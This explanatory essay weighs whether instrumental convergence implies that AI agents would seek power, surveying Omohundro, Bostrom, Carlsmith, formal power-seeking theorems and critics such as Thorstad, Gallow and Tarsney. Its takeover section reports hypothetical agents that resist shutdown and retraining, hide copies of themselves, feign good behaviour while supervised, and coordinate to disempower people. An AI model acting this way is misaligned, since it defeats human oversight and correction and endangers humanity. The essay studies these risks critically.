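# Does instrumental convergence imply that powerful AI agents will seek to disempower humanity, and does the argument prove too much?

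## How does the argument run from useful means to takeover?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as survival, resources and power, serve a very wide range of ends. Since the late 2000s, AI researchers and philosophers have used it to argue that a powerful AI agent whose goals differ from ours would have reason to take control of the world away from people, almost regardless of what its goals were. Critics reply that this argument proves too much, meaning that the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. They point out that people, companies and large countries also have differing goals, yet rarely attempt world domination.

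The argument starts from a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. For example, someone driving to see her sister stops for petrol. She wants the visit for its own sake, but she would skip the petrol if the car ran without it. A stranger who doesn't know where other drivers are going can still safely predict that most of them will stop to refuel sooner or later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the argument's best-known defenders, apply the refuelling comparison to AI in *Instrumental Convergence* (2025), a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that we can predict an AI's instrumental goals rather better than its final ones.

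### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for a conference held in March 2008, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. In the accompanying talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being unplugged would end its games, an outcome close to worthless by that goal, so a robot able to foresee this would try to prevent it. He predicted that it would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later reduced the self-protection part of his argument to one conditional sentence about chess and off switches. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, while some people at his lectures had objected angrily.

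Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Besides protecting itself, a goal-seeking system will try to improve its own software and hardware, because an improvement helps with everything it does afterwards. Since a botched change could permanently alter its goals, it will do this carefully, studying its own workings, spelling out its goals and guarding them against alteration. It will also try to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its money. An agent without such inconsistencies behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of the values it assigns to possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The system will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free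 energy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this list into a general thesis. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug. Nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, he remarked, although filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies. His own version is that several things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He expected this to predict behaviour better as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. He named five such things:

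- Self-preservation. An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for that goal if it is still around.
- Goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. A future self with other goals will work for other things. For software Bostrom thought this more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy ends.
- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and better information tend to produce better decisions.
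- Technological perfection. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any project, including backup systems and defences.

Bostrom attached exceptions to most of these. An agent may change its own final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He also gave the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain once it has fixed itself to a rock and has less need of it. His most important exception concerns resources. Expansion may not be worth the effort for agents that can't easily gather and use resources, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. He conceded that the last case involves strategic considerations "that we do not currently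 fully comprehend". His original thesis was therefore about a wide range of cases rather than all of them, and its boldest predictions were about an agent with no serious rivals.

### Why intelligence would not supply better goals

The argument for worrying about an intelligent machine relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis as well as a list of useful means. The thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Otherwise, a machine bright enough to outwit humanity might also be bright enough to see that it ought not to. A superintelligence, an intellect far better than people in virtually every field, could conceivably have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi.

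The thesis depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. Bostrom used the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can apply to any goal. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the thesis, since it implies that learning about the world never produces a new motive by itself. But Bostrom did not want to rest the thesis on Hume. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, an agent could plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, still included moral realism, the view that there are such facts, among four directions from which he probed the theory for weaknesses. Another was the messiness of human motives. *Arguing orthogonality published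 form* defends a narrower thesis, first for theoretical agents and then for practical ones. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad spectrum of goals.

The argument for takeover depends on orthogonality. If an agent came to care about people as it grew more intelligent, it might still gather resources, but it would stop where doing so hurt us. Orthogonality means that intelligence doesn't guarantee this limit, so developers have to build it in. But the thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence some particular goal would be easy in practice. It also does not imply that any AI system people actually build will have a dangerous goal. To show that, the argument needs a further claim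 about how AI development goes. Bostrom claimed that a mind with a simple, alien goal would probably be easier to make than one with human values. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that current methods can leave a system with an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can neither predict nor shape well.

### The case for takeover

Suppose developers have built a misaligned AI agent, one with goals they did not intend and would not want. Its final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and it is far more capable than any human organisation.

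The agent could calculate more decimals with more computers, and even all of Earth's resources would not be enough. Bostrom imagined it launching a single spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, so that colonizing most of the reachable universe would take the agent little more than the resources for the first launch. Because expansion would take so little, even an agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to expand, since it could use the surplus to plan better and to fortify that planet.

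People are an obstacle to this because they hold the resources now. They can also switch the agent off, which would end its calculations, or retrain it to want something else, which would be about as bad for its present goal. They can also build another AI with different goals, which would compete for the same matter and energy. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this last danger because the agent does not control the deadline. Another laboratory might finish first, and that risk could push the agent to act early, while it is still immature.

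A sufficiently capable agent could remove all of these threats at once by taking control. Takeover here means that an AI system, or several together, deliberately gains control over humanity against its will. One agent could do this alone if its lead were large enough for complete world domination, which is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Until it has such a lead, the agent has good reason to behave well, since people would shut down a machine that alarmed them. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch what it might do in the meantime. The agent avoids suspicion, places hidden copies of itself where nobody would look, and hires people for small, innocent-looking jobs until it has its own factories and supply chains. It waits until then to deprive humans of the means to interfere. Bostrom made the same point in 2012 with an agent that wants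 to calculate decimals of pi. While the agent is weak, cooperating may be the best way to get more decimals, but once it expects to get more by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". If that is right, we can infer little about what an agent would do unsupervised from its good behaviour under supervision.

The agent in this argument doesn't hate anyone. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "The issue is not malice, but indifference". Omohundro's resource-gathering agent has no prior reason to care whom it hurts, and Bostrom observed that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. The outcome can be bad even if the agent never uses people's atoms. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which analyzes the AI that turns the world into paperclips, places the catastrophe earlier,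 at the point where the machine has devoted enough resources to become the most powerful agent, and treats what it manufactures afterwards as secondary.

Several agents might also take over together. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of the online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is plausible that one AI would come to dominate, but that a group of AIs might also coordinate without including humans, perhaps by building a single successor to represent their combined goals. A coalition that had already divided the world's resources would not want to divide them again with newcomers.

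The goal of calculating endless decimals may make the argument look easier than it is, because that goal can never be satisfied. But even an agent with a modest goal might not stop when its job is done. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check the checks. He returned to the problem in his 2014 book, this time with a million paperclips. As *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* reports the passage, a superintelligence that reasons by probabilities can never be completely certain that it has reached its target. If it wants at least a million paperclips, it makes extra ones as insurance. If it wants exactly a million, it builds ever more computing power to check whether it has them.

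The same reasoning applies even to a goal as small as making at least one paperclip. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, so its expected utility equals its probability of having succeeded. After making and inspecting one paperclip, it estimates this probability at 0.999999. If a second paperclip or another inspection would raise the estimate to 0.9999995, continuing has an expected utility half a millionth higher than stopping, and the agent values nothing else that would count against this. So even this goal might give the agent a reason to seek control over its surroundings, which could raise the probability further by preventing anyone from interrupting the inspections or tampering with its memory.

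The agent might also not attempt a takeover. Bostrom's footnote requires that further effort have no downside the agent cares about, and that no other action have a higher expected utility. An agent that put even a slight value on saving effort would stop after a few checks. An agent that could keep counting without disturbing anyone would have no need to fight humanity over half a millionth. The example shows that a small target does not by itself make an agent safe, but not that most agents with small targets would attempt a takeover.

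### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument so far assumes a single superintelligence that maximises expected utility and is far more capable than everyone else. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) tried to state the core of the worry without those assumptions. He wrote about what he called APS systems, which are "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people.

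His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each one assumes that the earlier ones hold. The short labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026).

| Premise | What Carlsmith claims | Does it lean on instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | No |
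| 2. Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them. | No |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy. | Yes |
| 4. Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with large effects (say, over a trillion dollars of damage between them). | Yes |
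| 5. Disempowerment | This grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Yes, for how much power the systems would seek |
| 6. Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe: it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | No, this is a judgement of value |

Instrumental convergence supports Power-Seeking directly, because if power helps with very many goals, systems with the wrong goals will often have a reason to seek it. It also supports Alignment Difficulty. If developers could readily find useful goals that power does not serve, they could give their systems those goals and worry less about getting the rest right. Such goals seem hard to find, which is partly why Alignment Difficulty is plausible. Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone aimed at it. This premise requires systems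 to go much further than seeking some power, since a system that takes a little more computing time than its owners allowed has sought power without threatening anyone's future. It does not require a single takeover, because many separate grabs for power could add up to the same loss.

Carlsmith's version of the convergence thesis is more guarded than Bostrom's. He holds that if an APS system sometimes plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, then in general and by default we should expect that, on some inputs, it would also seek power they did not intend it to have. His reason is that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", since he uses the word for whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. This is close to the broad sense of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The usefulness of power is then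 nearly a truism, but it doesn't settle what a particular system will do, so Carlsmith treats his thesis as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid meant to supply two towns. In certain storms, a fault in its objectives leads it to supply only one. That is harmful, but it doesn't threaten the whole future unless the system does something like hack into extra computers to improve its calculations or resist people who try to take it off the grid. Training might produce a planner that never considers such steps, but Carlsmith suspects this would be delicate to achieve, because the system would have to repeatedly overlook something obvious from its own model of the world. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek. The agents learned to seize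 movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although nothing in their reward mentioned blocks or ramps. He admits that this evidence is modest, because the world was a small simulation and it is unclear how far the agents were planning at all. He also lists this part of the argument among the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead. He put the chance that all six premises hold at about 5 per cent in 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

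### Three claims inside one thesis

Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two claims joined by the word "implying". The first is about what would help agents reach their goals, and the second is about what agents will do. Thorstad notes that many later writers define instrumental convergence using only the first claim, then assume or argue that the second follows. He separates the two and adds a stronger claim that the case for catastrophe requires. The agent that calculates pi can illustrate all three claims.

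- Goal Realization is the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations. More computers, and freedom from interference, would in fact get the agent more decimals.
- Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would in fact pursue power. The agent would set about getting the computers and the freedom.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. The agent would keep going past the point at which people could ever take back control.

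Thorstad doubts that the leading arguments, including a family of theorems about power-seeking that others have offered as proof, establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

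## What do the formal results about power-seeking prove?

The argument so far has relied on loose phrases such as "a wide range of goals", and people can reasonably disagree about how wide the range is. Since 2015, several researchers have tried to replace these phrases with definitions and proofs. They describe an agent's situation mathematically, consider many goals it might have, and work out what an ideally rational agent would do for each. Critics mostly accept the proofs but dispute what they imply about the AI systems people will build.

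### Taking resources from places the agent values less

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares offered one of the earliest models in 2015. As Thorstad explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), their universe consists of separate regions. At each time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, trying to maximise the total utility it assigns to their states. The theorems concern what they call a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes yields more. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, adding a feasible cheap lunch there never makes an optimal plan worse. If the agent could use the proceeds to gain more utility elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the agent does care, but no change in the region could alter its utility by more than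 some amount *c*, the same conclusion holds when the proceeds would add more than *c* elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. Turning a 1 into a disordered X releases a unit of energy, and spending a unit of energy turns a 0 into a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose humans live in a region with weight 1 and another region has weight 3. If the agent burns a 1 in the human region, it loses 1 unit of utility per time step, but it can use the energy to create a 1 in the other region and gain 3. It will therefore strip the human region even though it values the 1s there. If the weights are swapped, the agent will strip the other region to create 1s in the human region.

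Benson-Tilsen and Soares thought that even an agent that gave our region a high weight would be unlikely to leave it in a state that suited people. The agent would still rearrange the region, setting many bits to 1 and burning the rest, and human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that the theorems do not support this claim about human preferences. The weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and nothing in the model suggests that designers would give humanity a low weight. He grants that an agent indifferent to us would treat us badly.

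The model therefore shows what follows from a given set of values, but to support instrumental convergence, a result would have to hold for many such sets.

### Turner and colleagues' model

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, attempted this. They were partly answering researchers who suspected that fears of power-seeking machines simply project human instincts onto software. Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard description of the problems that reinforcement learning systems solve by trial and reward. It has three ingredients:

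- States. A state is a situation the agent can be in. There are finitely many, and the agent's action in one state determines which state comes next, or the chances of each.
- Rewards. A reward function R gives every state a number, and it plays the part of the agent's final goal.
- Discounting. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent.

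A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest discounted total. Write V(s, R) for the total that an optimal policy earns from state s under reward function R. Turner and colleagues then define power more narrowly than as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. For them it is the average of the best value the agent could attain from a state, taken over the reward functions it might have:

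Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can no longer change that reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing as γ approaches 1. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted future rewards add up to 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 brings this back to 1.

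Their example is a small map. From the starting point, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down permanently. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other each time it enters. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The left-hand room falls between them, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

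These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If the only function rewarded nothing except shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a conclusion that did not depend on guessing the agent's goals, so they counted relabelled goals. Relabelling a reward function keeps the same numbers but assigns them to different states. Power(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(s′) then means that, whichever distribution of reward functions we start from, at least as many of its relabelled versions give s strictly more power than s′ as give it strictly less. This definition allows a tie, so it is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most".

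The theorems compare the options an agent has in different states. For each policy available from s, we can record how often the agent would visit every state, with later visits counting for less. F(s) is the set of all these records. It contains a copy of F(s′) if we can swap the labels of some pairs of states and thereby turn every record in F(s′) into one in F(s). In the simplified form that Thorstad gives them, the two main theorems are:

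- A state that offers more options tends to give more power. Whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), it follows that Power(s) ≥ₘₒₛₜ Power(s′).
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P(s, a) be the probability that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose actions a and a′ lead into regions that the agent cannot reach by doing anything else in s, and the options behind a contain a copy of those behind a′. Then P(s, a) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, a′).

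The proofs depend on symmetry. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right strictly better. The swap turns different left-favouring functions into different right-favouring ones, so at least as many functions favour going right as going left. The right-hand room also has an option with no counterpart on the left, which can make the right-favouring functions more numerous.

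Both theorems hold for every discount rate, but few environments are symmetrical enough to satisfy their conditions. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a further result for perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. For most reward functions, in the same sense, such an agent will not settle permanently in any given state. Shutdown is a state it can never leave, so it will usually avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on one final screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of configurations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

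### A worked example

Suppose a patient agent will settle in one of four outcomes. One is shutdown, and the other three require it to stay on. The agent knows how much it values each outcome, but we don't, so we treat the four values as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the best one requires staying on is 3/4.

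Counting relabelled goals gives the same result. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to four outcomes. Shutdown receives the highest value in 6 of them, and an outcome that requires staying on receives it in the other 18. If 99 outcomes required staying on, the probability that one of them received the highest value would be 99/100. The calculation doesn't involve a survival instinct, so it is a fair answer to the objection that only a humanlike machine could have a reason to avoid being switched off.

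The step from staying switched on to threatening people is much less secure. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. They also built an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so a position that is enormously valuable for a few goals can have high power even if most goals are slightly better served elsewhere. As Thorstad points out, an agent with power in Turner and colleagues' sense is just well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

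The original theorems also apply only to optimal policies, and real systems rarely learn optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli removed this restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). A retargetable decision-maker is, roughly, one that we can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its reward function. They showed that this definition covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes, and that such procedures tend to seek power under most parameter settings. The extension includes many agents that make mistakes, but it still relies on counting parameter settings.

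### Dreamland

Thorstad attacks the counting with an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each state, it does something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

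If nine harmless outcomes replace shutdown in the worked example, there are twelve outcomes in total, and the best one is among the harmless nine with probability 9/12. The same reasoning that gave a 3/4 chance that the agent would have reason to stay on now gives a 3/4 chance that it would have reason to retire.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems face an awkward choice. They could accept the prediction, but then developers could remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they could object that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine outcomes hardly differ and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this objection, but it undermines the original count. If the agent values all nine equally, they count as one outcome, and the probability that it is the best falls from 9/12 to 1/4. The answer then depends on how finely we divide the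 possibilities, and the theorems include no rule for doing so.

A defender of the theorems could reasonably treat Dreamland as one outcome and the rest of the world as many, on the assumption that agents will mostly care about the state of the outside world. Counting one sheep rather than another changes nothing outside the agent, while an agent acting in the world can bring about outcomes that differ in almost everything a goal could be about. The assumption is plausible for systems that people build to do useful work, but it is an assumption about their goals, and the point of counting relabelled goals was to avoid making any.

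### Which goals would training produce?

Thorstad also objects that relabelled versions of an agent's goals have no effect on what it does, because it acts on the goals it has. This objection applies even if everyone agrees on how to count. At most, the count might show that an agent willing to be shut down was lucky to turn out that way, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it a relabelled goal.

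He doubts that this follows. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning his four values to them rank a crime highest, but his upbringing is no more likely to have produced a criminal. Similarly, the number of harmful things an AI system could do is little evidence of how likely its training is to make it want to do them.

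Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, conceding in a footnote that some relabelled reward functions may be more likely to arise in practice than others. They argued that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under their conditions. They added that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for bad kinds of power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which develops the same theory, makes its prediction only insofar as learned policies optimise the reward function they were trained on. To apply the theorems to an actual system, we would therefore need to know which reward functions developers choose and whether training produces something that maximises them. The theorems do not settle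 either question, but they do suggest that developers will usually have to give an agent a reason to accept being switched off.

### What follows if desires really are random?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI system's goals might be random, and asks how much would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign each "world", or way things might turn out for all she knows, a number for how much she likes it. We have no reason to expect her to like one world more than another. For any world, the number is as likely to be a given distance above the average as the same distance below it, and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about the others. The worlds include Sia's own actions, so she can care about those as well as their results. For instance, if she wants to calculate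 pi, she might dislike taking time off to fight people.

In a single choice between two options, Sia turns out to be exactly as likely to prefer either of them. This holds for seizing a power station and leaving it alone. Gallow finds biases only when there are more options, or when some choices lead on to others:

- Leaving less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average over many worlds, and averaging tends to pull it towards the middle. An option with a certain result is more often the best one available, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, which assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.
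- Preserving her desires. Suppose that with her present desires Sia could later choose either *a* or *b*, while a change of desires would make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two worlds, and changing them gives her one. If all the values come from the same distribution, keeping them is best with probability 2/3.
- Having more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one. She can take today's prize or wait. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, she prefers one of the later nine with probability 9/10.

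Only the preservation of desires is on Bostrom's list, as goal-content integrity. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection or resource acquisition. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she would choose with a better mind. A bias towards having more choices later is also different from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Since the safe option leads to no further choices, the bias makes her more likely to play Russian roulette.

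Gallow is similarly cautious about human extinction. A world without people might contain fewer choices for Sia, because other agents tend to force decisions on her. An attempt to eliminate humanity might also leave much to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. And even if the biases made extermination more likely than gardening, it could still be unlikely, just as people asked to pick a number between one and a billion rarely choose 500,000,000, even though they choose it more often than 456,034.

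This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive catastrophe from rationality alone. It is less clear how far it applies to agents with recognisable goals, because Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one world is no evidence of how much she likes another. An agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi doesn't fit this assumption, since it will value two worlds with the same number of decimals about equally, and a world with more decimals above both. If more computers reliably produce more decimals, it has a reason to acquire them that an agent with randomly chosen desires would usually lack. But this reasoning assumes something about the content of the agent's desires, which is what Gallow says the argument needs to do.

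### Four ways to rank positions by power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to avoid the assumptions about rewards and environments that limit the earlier theorems. In his framework, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. A lottery is a set of probabilities for those outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of one and a 30 per cent chance of another. An agent has more power at a given position in the tree when its available strategies let it secure a wider range of lotteries. This is close to the ordinary idea of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

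Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goals. We have no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, and the only pattern of preferences we rule out is indifference among all outcomes. He asks how such a "random agent" would choose between two positions. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1. The table gives his results for four rankings.

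| Ranking | A gives more power than B when | Strongest kind of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside the range that A offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A would offer all of B's lotteries and more, once we relabel the outcomes in B | Weak |
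| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries would all lie inside A's range with room to spare, once we relabel the outcomes in B | Strict |

Inclusion is not absolutely convergent because the additional lotteries may be worthless to a particular agent, which will then be indifferent between the two positions. Interiority is, because an agent that cares about anything at all can use the extra room to shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

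These rankings lend some support to the traditional list. Money, energy and computing power can come close to interiority, because they raise the chance of success at almost anything. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. Survival also usually counts as an increase in power, on the idealised assumption that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. Gallow does not get this result, because he allows Sia to care whether she is dead or idle.

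However, inclusion and interiority rarely apply, because most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, so neither position includes the other. Permuted inclusion compares more positions, because it ignores which outcomes the agent can reach, but it predicts less. Suppose one option gives a 1/2 chance of outcome X, a 1/3 chance of Y and a 1/6 chance of Z. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries over X, Y and Z, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 respectively, and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Permuted inclusion ranks the second option higher, since swapping X and Y turns the first option's only lottery into one of the second's. But an agent that prefers X to Y will take the first option and an agent that prefers Y will take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

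### Why no complete ranking works

Tarsney proves that a ranking of positions cannot be even weakly convergent if it compares every pair of positions and also favours the one it ranks strictly higher. This applies, for example, to a ranking that uses a single number for how much power each position gives.

A case with four outcomes illustrates his proof. In the first position, which we can call Veto, the agent rules out one outcome and each of the other three then has a 1/3 chance. In the second, Boost, it raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Each would use its position as well as it could:

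| Agent | Expected utility of Veto | Expected utility of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers Veto because it only needs to prevent the one bad outcome, which would keep its 1/6 chance under Boost. The hard-to-please agent prefers Boost because it needs the one good outcome to happen. We can't infer which kind of agent to expect from our ignorance about goals. Even if we favour no outcome over another, almost all possible agents might be easy to please, or almost all might be hard to please. Veto should rank higher in the first case and Boost in the second, so no single ranking is right in both, and ranking them equally is wrong in both.

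Predictions about choices like this one therefore need information about where an agent's goals come from. Thorstad and Gallow reach much the same conclusion with different arguments. Tarsney nevertheless does not find weak probabilities reassuring. He says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He most wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off, but calculating this would require a well-supported account of its goals.

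### Near-absolute power

The difficulty about ranking shrinks as the available power grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. This ability would let both the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent get an expected utility of 1, the maximum. No expected-utility maximizer could do better without it, and most would do worse. The definition is an idealisation, but an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty would be nearly as well off. Tarsney concludes that such power will tempt most expected-utility maximizers, unless they already expect very good results without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

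The first exception makes a large difference in the four-outcome example. Suppose near-absolute power would let an agent bring about its preferred outcome with probability 0.99, with the remaining 0.01 falling on an outcome it values at 0. A hard-to-please agent in the Boost position would raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.99 by accepting the offer. An easy-to-please agent in the Veto position would see its expected utility fall from 1 to 0.99, even if acquiring the power took no resources.

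Tarsney also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one person's power to get a topping would depend on the others' lacking the power to prevent it. A misaligned agent and humanity would want different things, so their situation would probably be more like this second case. But Tarsney does not prove a theorem about when an agent would gain by disempowering others.

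His positive results therefore matter most if some future system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If AI systems are instead among many comparable powers, where even the strongest can't expect to get close to absolute power and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value, then convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what they will do.

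## Does finding power useful mean pursuing it at any cost?

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but says he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Goal Realization can therefore be true of an agent while Goal Pursuit is false. An agent with several goals may find something extremely useful for one of them and still not pursue it because of the others.

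Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish. Thorstad wants his salary every month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people would commit a robbery to get more of it, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. He doesn't think people hold back only because they expect to fail, since most also find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also argues that, without substantial further assumptions, the usefulness of survival does not show that agents would resist being switched off to the point of existential catastrophe. Svarc similarly argues that a paper by Cappelen and colleagues never substantiates its claim that extremely powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

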